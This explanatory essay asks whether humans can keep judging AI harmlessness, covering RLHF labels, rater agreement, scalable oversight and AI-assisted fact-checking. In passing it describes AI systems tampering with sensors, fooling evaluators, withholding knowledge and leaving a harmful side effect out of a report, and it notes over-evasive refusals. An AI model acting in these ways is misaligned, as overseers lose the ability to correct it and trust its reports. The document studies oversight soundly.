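# Will judging whether AI is harmless outrun human competence?

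## What is judged when an AI's behaviour is called harmless?

AI developers call an AI output or action harmless if it neither injures anyone nor helps someone else to do so. Companies that build general-purpose assistants, including OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Anthropic (Claude), train them to be harmless. This training relies on people, or AI models following instructions that people wrote, to compare outputs and mark the harmful ones. Assistants now write software, do research and work for days at a stretch with little supervision. People disagree about whether humans can keep judging the harmlessness of such work, and the disagreement is hard to settle partly because "judging harm" covers several quite different abilities.

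*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed that an AI counts as aligned with human preferences and values if it is helpful, honest and harmless. It described a harmless assistant as one that avoids offensive or discriminatory language, refuses to help build a bomb, and takes care when its advice could have serious consequences. This list includes both harm the system does itself and harm it helps a person do. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) explicitly counts a reply as harmful if it either hurts the user or helps the user pursue a harmful aim.

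Developers have since widened the list of things that can do harm. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, covers statements, artifacts such as essays and code, and actions such as searching the web. It treats harm that Claude causes directly as generally worse than harm that comes about through another person's free choice, much as a locksmith who breaks into a house is more to blame than one who taught the burglar to pick locks. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sorts harm by how it comes about. An assistant may pursue the wrong goal, as when a user asks it to clean up the desktop and it deletes all the files. It may make a mistake in a task it has understood, such as giving a wrong medication dose, even though nobody involved wishes any harm. Or it may follow an instruction that was harmful to begin with.

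An assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless, as Bai and colleagues remark. Similarly, an overseer, meaning whoever judges the AI's output or action, would never miss a harm if they flagged every output, so a competent overseer must also clear harmless outputs. Anthropic gives the example of someone who asks which household chemicals are dangerous to mix. The answer keeps most people safe but could help a few make something harmful.

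### How a judgement becomes a training signal

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the method in its title, known as RLHF, works. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and tried to provoke it into harmful replies, such as helping to plan a bank robbery. At each turn they saw two replies and picked the more harmful one, using their intuition because they were given no definition of harm. The researchers used about 44,000 of these comparisons, together with a larger set about helpfulness, to train a preference model (a kind of reward model), a second network that predicts which reply a person would choose and gives any reply a score. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant until its replies scored well.

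The preference model therefore shapes the assistant by extrapolating from the crowdworkers' choices to replies that no person has read. Random errors tend to average out over thousands of comparisons, but the model learns systematic errors, which an overseer makes every time a certain kind of case comes up, as though they were part of the standard. In the same project, for example, the team did not expect its workers to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred replies containing web links that led nowhere.

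A model can also supply the labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues had a model compare pairs of replies against about ten written principles, and used its choices instead of human labels for harm. Anthropic now has Claude use a much longer constitution to write example conversations and rank possible responses, and can train later models on the results. People still judge, but only when they write the principles and when they check how the trained model behaves.

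### Seeing, foreseeing, valuing, independence

An overseer who judges an output harmless has done four things, usually without separating them. She has seen what the system did, foreseen what would follow from it, decided whether those consequences are bad (called valuing here), and reached her verdict without being influenced by the system.

If a student asks for comments on an essay and the assistant calls him an idiot, the overseer can see the whole offence in one line. She can easily foresee its effect, because people have a lifetime's experience of insults. Valuing it takes a little more thought, because the user may have wanted to be insulted. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that a user may ask the assistant to roast him, and that the model should then generally oblige. But the overseer could read that request in the same conversation. Her judgement also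 stays independent, because an insult aimed at somebody else is unlikely to win her over.

Suppose a company gives an AI agent, a system that acts through software tools, a week on its servers to cut the hosting bill. By Friday the bill is down by a third.

Seeing what the agent did and why is already difficult. It has run several thousand commands, and although an engineer could understand almost any one of them, nobody is going to read them all and hold them in mind together. The reasons for the commands may not be visible either. Some of OpenAI's models, for example, work through a problem in a hidden chain of thought, and users and developers see at most a summary of it.

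Among the changes, the agent switched off a nightly copy of a database that looked unused. Nothing happens at first, but if a disk fails in the spring, several years of customer records will be lost. To foresee that, the overseer would have to know how this company's systems depend on each other. Anthropic asks Claude to weigh how probable, severe and reversible a harm is and how many people it would affect, and each of these requires a forecast or at least an estimate. OpenAI notes that a model can go only by what it can observe in the current interaction, and rarely knows how its work will be used downstream or what safeguards exist elsewhere. An overseer who has only the log is in much the same position.

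Even if somebody notices the missing copies, they still have to judge whether switching them off was wrong. The company might accept a small risk for a large saving, but its customers, whose records these are, might not, and nobody asked them. OpenAI's guidance on side effects (consequences that the task did not call for) favours reversible steps, actions in proportion to the objective and few bad surprises, all balanced against finishing the job quickly and well. It does not fix how much weight each consideration gets. Askell and colleagues expected from the start that what counts as harmful would vary between people and cultures, and OpenAI argues that intelligence alone cannot tell anyone which trade-offs to make in matters of value. A more intelligent overseer would therefore not necessarily judge such cases better.

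The evidence may also not be independent of the agent being judged. The manager who signs off the week's work will most likely read the agent's own report of it. The agent chose what to include, and its training rewarded the kind of text that people rate highly. Even without any intention to deceive, it could put the savings at the top and leave out the database. Anthropic defines manipulation as influence through illegitimate means that bypass a person's rational agency, but a judge can be misled by much less, including polished writing. Bai and colleagues tested a preference model that had learned from human choices and found three cases where it was confidently wrong. In each, it scored a thorough, sophisticated-sounding answer containing misleading information above an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst case, researchers had written the misleading answer themselves as a test.

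A week of unattended work is already realistic. Anthropic reports in *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days to write a complete proof of the theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Readers therefore don't have to trust Claude's reasoning. No comparable checker exists for a week of work on a company's servers, where the standard is whether the work has hurt anyone or will, and that standard has no formal definition.

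The four abilities are worth keeping separate because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Fuller logs would help the overseer see what the agent did, but would not help settle the argument about the customers' records. Barring the agent from summarising its own work would protect her independence, but would give her far more to read.

### Whose competence, and with how much time

"Human competence" is just as vague. A crowdworker may spend a minute on a reply. An expert with an hour can look things up and run the code. A group of experts with a year can carry out experiments, talk to the people affected and wait to see what happens. Any of them may also have an AI to help. In the case of the insulted student, a minute is enough for a crowdworker. In the case of the servers, a good engineer with an hour might well find the discontinued copies but miss something subtler. A team with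 a year could probably reconstruct the whole episode, but the disk may have failed by then.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that shows how much the level matters. Participants answered two sets of multiple-choice questions, one from specialised exams and one about short stories of about 5,000 words. The stories take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had only five. Any fluent, college-educated reader could answer the story questions with enough time, so only the time limit made participants incompetent to answer them. Participants could then consult an AI model that was itself often wrong. With its help, they scored up to 36 percentage points higher than they had unaided, and about 10 points higher than the model alone.

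This was a small trial, with five people per task and 100 questions each, and none of the questions asked about harm. It still shows that AI help can move a person up a level, even when the helper is unreliable. It also shows how rough the levels are. On each task, one participant's unaided score was so far above the others' (84% against 57% on the exam questions) that the researchers excluded that person from the results, since the design required people who lacked the relevant knowledge or skill.

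Judging harmlessness takes time as well as ability. At an hour each, the 44,000 harm comparisons used for the crowdworker-trained assistant would take one expert about 22 years of full-time work. Experts with a year to spare can set principles, investigate incidents and audit samples, but they cannot label everything. The less expert judges who do most of the labelling may therefore miss a harm that an expert would recognise.

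The claim that AI has outrun human judgement of harm is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which part of the judgement and what level of overseer it refers to. For example, crowdworkers surely cannot foresee the results of an unfamiliar chemical procedure, but that was true long before AI and is a reason to hire chemists. It would be far more serious if no team of experts, given a year and the best AI help, could find out what an agent did, and hiring more experts would not solve that problem.

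### Supervising beyond one's own ability

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems on tasks where they may outperform an unaided overseer. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) described an early version of the problem, in which objectives take too many resources to evaluate frequently. Bowman and colleagues go further and ask for supervision that stays reliable once models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model has information its overseers lack or is actively misleading them. The usual proposals strengthen the overseer, for example by having one AI criticise another's work, having two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, or having a model break a large task into pieces small enough for a person to check.

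*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that such methods are hard to test because people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that need them. One answer is sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model on a task whose result experts can then check. If the overseer uses an AI helper that is not robustly aligned, the helper may bring hidden biases into the verdict, or a more capable model may exploit it. The overseer then loses some of the independence the helper was meant to protect.

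Research on weak-to-strong generalization takes the overseer's limits as given. The term means that a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's imperfect labels performs better than that supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) by training larger language models on labels produced by smaller ones. The hope is that the larger model will not simply copy the smaller one's mistakes, because it already has a good internal grasp of the task from its earlier training on vast amounts of text. The labels would then only have to indicate which part of that knowledge the supervisor wants it to use. For example, a model able to write complicated code presumably has some grasp of whether the code does what the user wanted, and flawed labels might be enough to make it apply that knowledge.

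### The two views

On one view, people will mostly remain able to judge whether an AI is harmless. Harm mostly befalls people, who are generally good at recognising it, and crowdworkers given no definition of harm produced labels that made an assistant much less harmful. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have its greatest advantage where people have intuitions that are easy to voice but hard to turn into rules, and harm seems to be such a subject. Burns and colleagues, though concerned about future systems, grant that RLHF is very effective when evaluators can tell good behaviour from bad. The AI models that assist overseers are also improving, and *Constitutional AI* reports that more capable models were markedly better at identifying harms. When in doubt, an overseer can err on the side of caution, which usually does little more than make the assistant somewhat less useful.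 If all this is right, research on supervising systems beyond human ability is needed mainly for other problems, such as judging whether difficult technical work is correct.

On the opposing view, the harms people recognise today are unrepresentative of those to come. An AI may produce scientific knowledge with a dangerous use that no overseer has thought of. It may change what someone believes over months, through steps that each look innocent. An agent may cause side effects that nobody sees until much later. Burns and colleagues imagine a model that has written a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably say whether the code was safe to run, or whether the model was answering their questions about it honestly. Caution offers little protection in such cases, because an overseer who does not know that she has missed something has no reason to be cautious. Her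 confident approval becomes a label for training the preference model, and further training then steers the system towards more of the same behaviour. People who hold this view want better oversight and better generalization for harmlessness at least as urgently as for any other quality of an AI, and they want both before the harms appear.

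## How well do people recognise ordinary harms today?

The case for trusting human judgement of harm starts with familiar harms, such as insults, discrimination, help with a burglary or bad advice to someone in distress. People may find it harder to judge new scientific knowledge, where even experts have to grade how dangerous an answer is, and flattery, which users often prefer to candour. Most measurements of how well people judge the familiar harms are of agreement, meaning how often two judges reach the same verdict on the same reply, because nobody has an independent list of which replies are harmful.

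In Anthropic's 2022 project to train an assistant by RLHF, researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves and picked the same reply as the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, when chance alone would have given 50%. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor compared with similar projects. The figure does not isolate harm, because the sample came from a test set that mixed harmlessness with helpfulness, and the underlying data held roughly two comparisons about helpfulness for every one about harm. Agreement on harm alone could have been higher or lower. The team had also selected the crowdworkers for their writing rather than their judgement, on the theory that people who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge well.

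Choosing the worse of two replies is also a hard test, since both may come from the same model and be about equally bad. In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers marked each reply safe or unsafe against a list of 14 kinds of harm, then ranked the replies. They agreed with each other about safety 66.53% of the time, hardly more often than the raters in Anthropic's project. Yet a model trained on all their labels correctly predicted the safe-or-unsafe mark for about 86% of replies, and the ranking for only about 70% of pairs. This suggests that people are more consistent about whether a reply is harmful than about which of two is worse.

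Training on such labels worked all the same. Over three rounds, the share of replies that crowdworkers considered harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on Dai and colleagues' test prompts. In Anthropic's sample, the largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from crowdworkers. One would expect this if many of the workers' odd choices were random slips. (The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, so not much should hang on it.)

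The same preference model scored 86% on a set of comparisons testing for helpful, honest and harmless replies. Another team had reported a mean human score of 75% on that set. Anthropic researchers had written both the questions and the answer key, so the result shows that the model matched their judgement better than the average test-taker did, not necessarily that it recognises good behaviour better than people do.

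### Harm labels without people

*Constitutional AI* (Bai et al., December 2022) replaced human harm labels with labels from a model. The method started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost anything, and then followed four steps.

1. **Critique.** The researchers gave the model a prompt that was likely to draw out a harmful reply, for example a request for help with hacking into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommended an app for the purpose. They then told it to identify what was harmful about its own reply, and it wrote that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
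2. **Revision.** They told the model to rewrite the reply without the harmful content, and it now advised against the hacking. They repeated critique and revision four times for each prompt, drawing at random from 16 written principles, and trained a fresh model on the revised replies together with ordinary helpful ones.
3. **AI comparison.** The new model wrote two replies to each of about 183,000 prompts. A separate model read the pair along with one of the principles, such as a request to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely say, and picked one. The researchers recorded how probable it considered each option, so that a close call counted as a close call.
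4. **Reinforcement learning.** These labels, mixed with about 135,000 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a preference model, and the rest went as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers who chatted with the finished assistants judged the one trained on AI labels to be at least as harmless as the one trained on human labels. But the comparison was not quite fair to the human labels. Crowdworkers in the earlier project had rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that", so the assistant trained on their labels learned to be evasive. For the new comparison, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer the reply that explained its objection when two were equally harmless. Some of the AI labels' advantage therefore comes from Anthropic having changed its view of what makes a good refusal.

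The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised replies were still generally less harmful. For harms this plain, a rough idea of what is wrong seems to be enough to make a reply less harmful.

### How much agreement is luck

AI judges are now common in safety testing, and researchers usually check them against human raters. In *MHSafeEval*, Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) studied chatbots acting as mental-health counsellors. They had GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, rate 100 simulated counselling dialogues for harm, and asked two experts with counselling qualifications to judge the same dialogues independently. The AI judge agreed with one expert 86.8% of the time and with the other 80.0%. Agreement was 77.9% when a dialogue counted as harmful only if both experts said so.

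These numbers look comfortable until one asks how often the judges would have agreed by luck. Suppose two raters each call 90% of items harmful, but pick them at random. They will both say "harmful" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and both say "harmless" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82% without having read a word. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, then

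$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would give. If our two raters agree on 86% of items when chance would give 82%, their kappa is (0.86 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.22. Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on 63% of items when chance would give about 50%, so their kappa is about 0.26. An agreement rate of 86% can therefore be slightly worse than one of 63% after accounting for chance.

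In the counselling study, kappa lay between 0.327 and 0.387, which counts as fair on a common scale. The underlying counts can be reconstructed from the published precision and recall. One expert gave a definite verdict on 91 dialogues and considered 82 of them harmful. The AI judge flagged 75 of those 82, but it also flagged five of the nine that the expert had cleared. The other expert cleared 23 of 90 dialogues, and the AI judge flagged 14 of those. The AI judge caught nearly everything the experts thought harmful but was poor at recognising what they thought harmless, which an overseer also needs to do.

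The experts also disagreed with each other. Of the 86 dialogues on which both gave a definite verdict, 24 were cleared by at least one expert. The stricter expert cleared only nine dialogues in all, so the two must have disagreed on at least 15.

Kappa is also a weak measure here, because Lee and colleagues designed their dialogues to provoke harm, which left few harmless ones to test the judge on. If the judge had correctly cleared three more of the nine dialogues that the first expert considered harmless, kappa would have risen from 0.33 to about 0.56. The sample is too small to say precisely how good this judge is. More worryingly, when Lee and colleagues had a small Google model judge the counsellors' replies again, it agreed with GPT-4o-mini on between 41% and 62% of them, depending on which model had played the counsellor. A developer would therefore get rather different labels depending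 on which judge they used.

### Disagreement about where to draw the line

Much of the disagreement about replies in these studies seems to arise because people set different thresholds for harm, rather than because one person knows something that another doesn't.

Some of the best evidence comes from Dai and colleagues, who found that agreement among crowdworkers was 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference, but 66.53% on safety and 69.00% on helpfulness when they judged the two separately. The raters knew no more about the replies in one case than in the other. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, and one reply gives a full, well-organised answer while another refuses and mentions the legal risks, nobody needs special knowledge to see that the first is more responsive and the second is safer. But to give one verdict, a rater must decide how much each quality counts, and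 different raters will decide differently. In spot checks, the researchers also approved at least 90% of the labels when the questions were separate, but less than 80% when they were combined.

AI judges also benefit from being told in advance what counts as harmful. *Beyond Binary Labels* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 236 replies and compared several ways of instructing a judge. With a generic safety prompt, the best judge matched the human labels 87.29% of the time. With a rubric for each prompt, listing the particular harms to look for and the exceptions to allow, it matched 95.34%. The same model had written the rubrics, which may have inflated its score, but two other judges also improved, by about five and nine points. A general policy on the type of harm, without a rubric for each prompt, did not improve the best judge.

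One test prompt asks for a warm, humorous explanation of cream-gas canisters, including how it feels to inhale the gas. The judge passed a reply that described the sensation but emphasised nerve damage, and failed another that described the pleasure with too little warning. A toxicologist would probably have nothing to add to either verdict, because both depend on someone deciding how much warning is enough.

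Some standards are openly matters of policy. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test chatbots against a code of conduct they drew up with advice from psychologists and trust-and-safety practitioners. Under the code, chatbots should not use "we" in a way that implies they are human, or present themselves as having feelings. An informed adult may override these defaults, for instance by asking for role-play. A rater who had never read the code could understand a conversation perfectly and still miss the violation. Similarly, the counselling study counted a dialogue as harmful from the second point of a five-point scale, which the judge's instructions labelled "Minimal Concern". Raising the threshold by one point would change many verdicts without any new information about the dialogues.

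When raters disagree about a threshold, AI has not outrun their competence. But policy does not explain all the disagreement. Dai and colleagues' raters disagreed about safety in a third of cases even when they judged it separately from helpfulness, and nobody has shown how much of that was due to carelessness. Experts can also miss a familiar harm. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the AI counsellor never says that the client is at fault, but asks rhetorical questions, built on the client's own goals, that lead the client to doubt themselves. The experts did not at first recognise this as blaming, although recognising when a client is being blamed is part of their profession.

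### What a test based on human labels can't show

By some measures, AI judges already agree with people more than people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026), two AI judges and three people each scored the same 80 samples of model output from 1 to 5 on twenty safety principles, with 4 or more counting as unsafe. Some samples were final answers and others were reasoning that preceded an answer. On final answers, the average kappa was 0.741 between an AI judge and a person, and 0.683 between two people. On reasoning, the figures were 0.708 and 0.623.

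These kappas are far higher than in the counselling study, but the two studies are hard to compare. Many of the 1,600 scores from each rater concern principles that are obviously irrelevant to the item being scored. For example, a question about poisoning someone's dinner raises no intellectual property problem, and agreement on such easy cases raises kappa. The sample is also small, so the gap between 0.741 and 0.683 may not mean much.

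Even if the gap is real, it would not show that the AI judges recognise harm better than people do. If people share a view of which replies are harmful, but each of them departs from it at random one time in five, two people will agree on 68% of replies (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An AI judge that has learned the shared view and applies it without error will agree with each of them on 80%. It is more consistent than any of them, which is useful when a developer needs 183,000 labels. But its judgements add nothing to the shared view of harm, and they reproduce any systematic error in that view.

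A test that treats human labels as correct cannot reveal such an error. In *Beyond Binary Labels*, the best judge matched the human labels on 95.34% of 236 replies, and Li and colleagues count the other 11 as its mistakes. The judge may have been wrong on all 11, but if it noticed a harm that the people had missed, it lost a mark for a correct answer. It also gained a mark whenever it missed the same harm as they did. A judge that was always right could therefore score lower than one that copied every human mistake.

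To test whether a judge notices harms that people miss, researchers need answers that do not depend on the raters' opinion. They could plant a known harm in the material or wait for the consequences to appear. How much they need such answers depends on the harm. If nearly everyone who reads a remark finds it insulting, then it is insulting, and raters have little room to be wrong, but a wrong dose of medicine injures the patient even if every rater approved it.

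## Why might human judgement of harm keep pace with AI?

A rater can miss a wrong dose, but doctors prevent most wrong doses even though few of them could develop a drug. Likewise, an overseer may not need to be as capable as the AI she judges. She may be able to check work she could not have done, look at results instead of methods, correct mistakes after they happen, get help from another AI, or refuse whatever she cannot assess.

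So far, overseers have mostly managed by reading what the models produce. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in the company's safety methods, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that people could still understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly. They sometimes wanted a model's help with a transcript, but only because it was long. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) that people could still read and understand model outputs.

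Both expected this to end once models become more capable than the people overseeing them. Leike compared the work after that point to trying to raise your score on a test that you can't see and don't fully trust. Both men know the models at first hand, but they work for the same company and were describing that winter's models, so their statements don't settle whether the same is true of later ones. People also may not read the outputs even when they can. Leike mentions in the same essay that Claude was already doing most of his team's transcript reading.

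### Checking work one could not have done

Three years earlier, while at OpenAI, Leike had argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that checking work is easier than producing it in a great many fields. Leike's first example comes from mathematics. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems take far longer to solve than to check. A large sudoku is a familiar example. Leike also gives everyday examples. A football crowd can see who is winning, shoppers can compare phones that they couldn't build, and employers can judge their staff without redoing everyone's job.

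Leike's most precise example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and its reviewers about 12 hours to assess, yet two committees given the same paper agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. Leike considers this very high, but it is less impressive after correcting for chance. The conference accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on 62.5%, so kappa is about 0.39. That is close to the best figure in the study of AI counsellors. Reviewing still provides a lot of signal for about 1% of the effort of writing the paper, though two committees can agree and both be wrong.

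Leike hoped that people could check alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people want, after an AI had done it. Whether people can also check for harm is an older dispute. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky denied that people could tell from a very capable AI's output whether its consequences would be good. Those consequences depend on the real world, which people understand only in part. If you can foresee every effect of an AI's plan, he argued, then the AI must be much weaker than you are in that field. For example, people in the thirteenth century who were shown a correct design for an air conditioner still would not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they had never heard of.

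Paul Christiano, who helped to develop RLHF, wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that the claim that humans could not check an AI's proposals, such as its contributions to alignment research, was probably wrong and clearly overconfident. He offered most of the disagreements in that post without argument, but for this one he appealed to experience in research and development, where he said checking is much easier than producing in practically every field.

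I think engineers' experience that checking is easy is real, but it comes mostly from checking whether a thing works, and one successful trial goes a long way towards showing that. Checking that a thing is harmless means ruling out every way it could hurt someone. Around 1930, chemists could easily confirm that the new CFC refrigerants kept food cold and were neither poisonous nor flammable. More than forty years passed before two chemists proposed, in 1974, that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. A comment under *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that people who think about the mathematical class NP get used to checking being easy because NP contains only problems whose answers are easy to check.

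Leike himself lists cases where checking is hard. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't tell whether the pills are contaminated without laboratory equipment. An overseer who suspects that a program hides something malicious can't run it to find out, and rewriting the program might be easier than finding the flaw.

Training can make AI output harder to judge. A comment on the essay *A minimal viable product for alignment* objects that if developers select work that looks good to a reviewer, they also select work that fools the reviewer. Leike accepts that models will at some point learn to fool their evaluators, but replies that an imperfect measure can be useful for a good while before then. This seems right for many everyday outputs. An overseer can probably judge work well above her own level if it is short, she can try it out safely, and nothing has selected it for getting past her.

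### Looking at results instead of methods

The medieval household in Yudkowsky's example would have noticed that the room was cold, even though they could not have explained the air conditioner. If harm is damage to things people care about, perhaps an overseer can watch those things and ignore how the AI works.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this idea with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI runs the vault's machinery, which is too complicated for the owners to follow. For any sequence of actions, the AI predicts what the security camera will show afterwards. The owners look at the predicted pictures and say which ones they like, and a second model learns to predict their verdicts. The AI then searches for actions that lead to pictures the owners would approve of. The owners can judge the pictures without understanding the machinery, because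 they only need to recognise a diamond on a pedestal.

The AI may find actions that replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the picture will look just as good. The owners could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would stop a sufficiently sophisticated plan, and they dislike having to defend the diamond against its own security system. They would rather ask the AI whether the diamond is still there, a question with no philosophical difficulty. To predict what a tampered camera will show, the AI must in some sense have predicted the tampering.

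One proposal is that answers to even very narrow questions may be enough to define an acceptable goal for a very powerful AI. The questions might cover little more than whether people are safe and whether the AI has left their thinking alone. People who are safe and uninfluenced can then take their time working out harder questions about what is good for them. This would spare the overseer most of the work of predicting consequences and much of the work of judging whether they are good.

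The remaining problem is getting honest answers from the AI. The obvious method, training it on questions from simple situations where people know the answer, may not make it answer honestly in complicated ones, because two different systems would pass this training. One reports what the AI has worked out about the diamond, while the other reports what a person would conclude from the video. Their answers differ only when people can't tell what happened, which is when the owners need the answer. If the people who write the training answers make mistakes, the second system fits the data better, because it reproduces the mistakes.

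Some evidence suggests that the problem is less severe in practice. Leike describes a 2022 OpenAI project that compared how well models could tell good answers from flawed ones with how well they could point out the flaws when asked. A large difference would have meant that the models could detect flaws they weren't mentioning. The difference was surprisingly small, but it did not shrink as models got larger, which worried him. Hubinger wrote in 2025 that in many situations models still did not reveal important information they had.

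Even with honest answers, someone has to decide which results count as damage. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, since an action that nobody would endorse under the best conditions can't be in line with those values. A critic replied online that people's answers depend on how a question is put and what they have been reading, and that a sufficiently good AI could predict a committee's verdict without the committee meeting. Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the prediction was accurate without consulting people. Their argument seems stronger, but people may be the final judges of whether an outcome is bad and still not know that it has happened.

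People may also learn of harm very late. Leike considers an AI that designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body, but can't explain how the drug works. People would have to test the drug on volunteers, and a trial would not reveal a side effect that takes many years to develop.

### Correcting mistakes afterwards

Finding an AI's mistakes late may be good enough if each mistake is small. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. For this to hold, no AI must be able to corrupt its training or seize control before people can correct it.

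In such a situation nobody has to anticipate tricky cases. The AI meets a new kind of case and handles it badly for a while, people notice and retrain it, and it improves. Christiano expresses the aim as a limit on how much worse the AI may do than an ideal one over its whole period of use:

$$\text{total shortfall} \le C\,\rho\,k\sqrt{T}$$

Here $T$ is the number of decisions, $\rho$ is the most that can be lost on any single decision, $k$ is the number of decisions the AI makes before it can learn from a given one, and $C$ is a constant. Since the total shortfall grows only with the square root of $T$, the average per decision is at most $C\rho k/\sqrt{T}$, a limit that shrinks as the AI is used for longer. If $C$ is 1 and $k$ is 1,000, the average after a million decisions could still be as bad as $\rho$, the worst possible. After 100 million decisions it can be at most a tenth of that.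 Christiano can prove such a limit only for learning systems simpler than neural networks, but expects something similar to hold for neural networks.

Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, gives a less formal version of this argument in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). He thinks alignment has turned out easier than people expected because developers can fail at it many times and learn from their mistakes. He argues that progress has been smooth and that no single new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else.

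The formula also shows that the argument is weak when $\rho$ is enormous, because correcting the mistake afterwards is then no use. One answer that helped somebody create mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, could do more damage than any retraining would make up for.

The delay $k$ can be a problem even when each mistake is fairly small, because it is measured in decisions, not days. Suppose the agent that switched off a company's database copies does the same for 1,000 similar companies a week. If the first disk fails after six months, the agent will have switched off 26,000 sets of copies before anyone learns of the mistake. Christiano's $k$ covers only the time needed for retraining, but a delay before the harm becomes visible has much the same effect. With $k$ at 26,000 and $C$ still at 1, the formula gives no guarantee until the agent has made 676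 million such decisions. This is a worst-case limit, and one failed disk would probably be enough for the agent to learn from, but by then many other companies would be exposed to the same loss.

Christiano introduced low-stakes alignment to isolate one part of the alignment problem, finding a good standard to train an AI on, and not as a reason for confidence. The argument assumes that somebody can supply that standard. He also describes how things could go wrong without any large mistake. Even in a world where safeguards force every big change to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days, the situation could deteriorate piece by piece if people understood none of the pieces. People might not need to understand each piece if they could see where things were heading, but they would then depend on accurate reports of how things were going, as the owners of the diamond did.

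### Getting help from an AI

In Filan's interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said that ordinary RLHF would not scale to much more capable systems, because it assumes that people understand in detail what the system is doing. He proposed having AI help people evaluate what such systems do. He was encouraged by an earlier OpenAI experiment in which people found 50% more flaws in a model's answers when a model helped them look.

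Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several kinds of help at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from responses written by Gemini, Google's AI model, and asked whether each was accurate. Carefully chosen human raters had supplied the correct answers. The team also trained an AI fact-checker that searched the web, selected quotations and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, took the most common verdict, and measured confidence by the share of runs that agreed with it. If confidence was 62% or lower, they used the majority verdict of several crowdworkers instead.

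| Who judged | Share of the 1,918 sentences judged correctly |
|---|---|
| One crowdworker, unaided | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowdworkers, unaided | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with unaided crowdworkers on the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| AI, with crowdworkers who saw the AI's evidence on the doubtful sentences | 91.3% |

The crowdworkers were less accurate than the AI overall, but they improved the result. On the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, their majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the AI. That is about 30 more correct verdicts, which accounts for the rise in accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%.

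How much the AI helped depended on what it showed people. In further trials on the doubtful sentences, individual crowdworkers who saw only the AI's search results and quotations were right 73.3% of the time, against 69.3% for those without help. Those who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much better when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they followed it instead of trusting themselves and did worse than unaided people. The two effects roughly cancelled out. The search results and quotations alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Jain and colleagues also tried showing people two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, a simple form of debate, but this made no difference.

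The last row of the table probably overstates the effect of the help. Anyone from the earlier trials could take part again, so some of the crowdworkers who saw the evidence had already practised the task. With practice, a single unaided crowdworker's score on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7% in a later round. The AI's evidence no longer helped these people on the doubtful sentences, and seeing its reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them significantly worse. Combining their judgements with the AI's still worked, and scored 90.3%.

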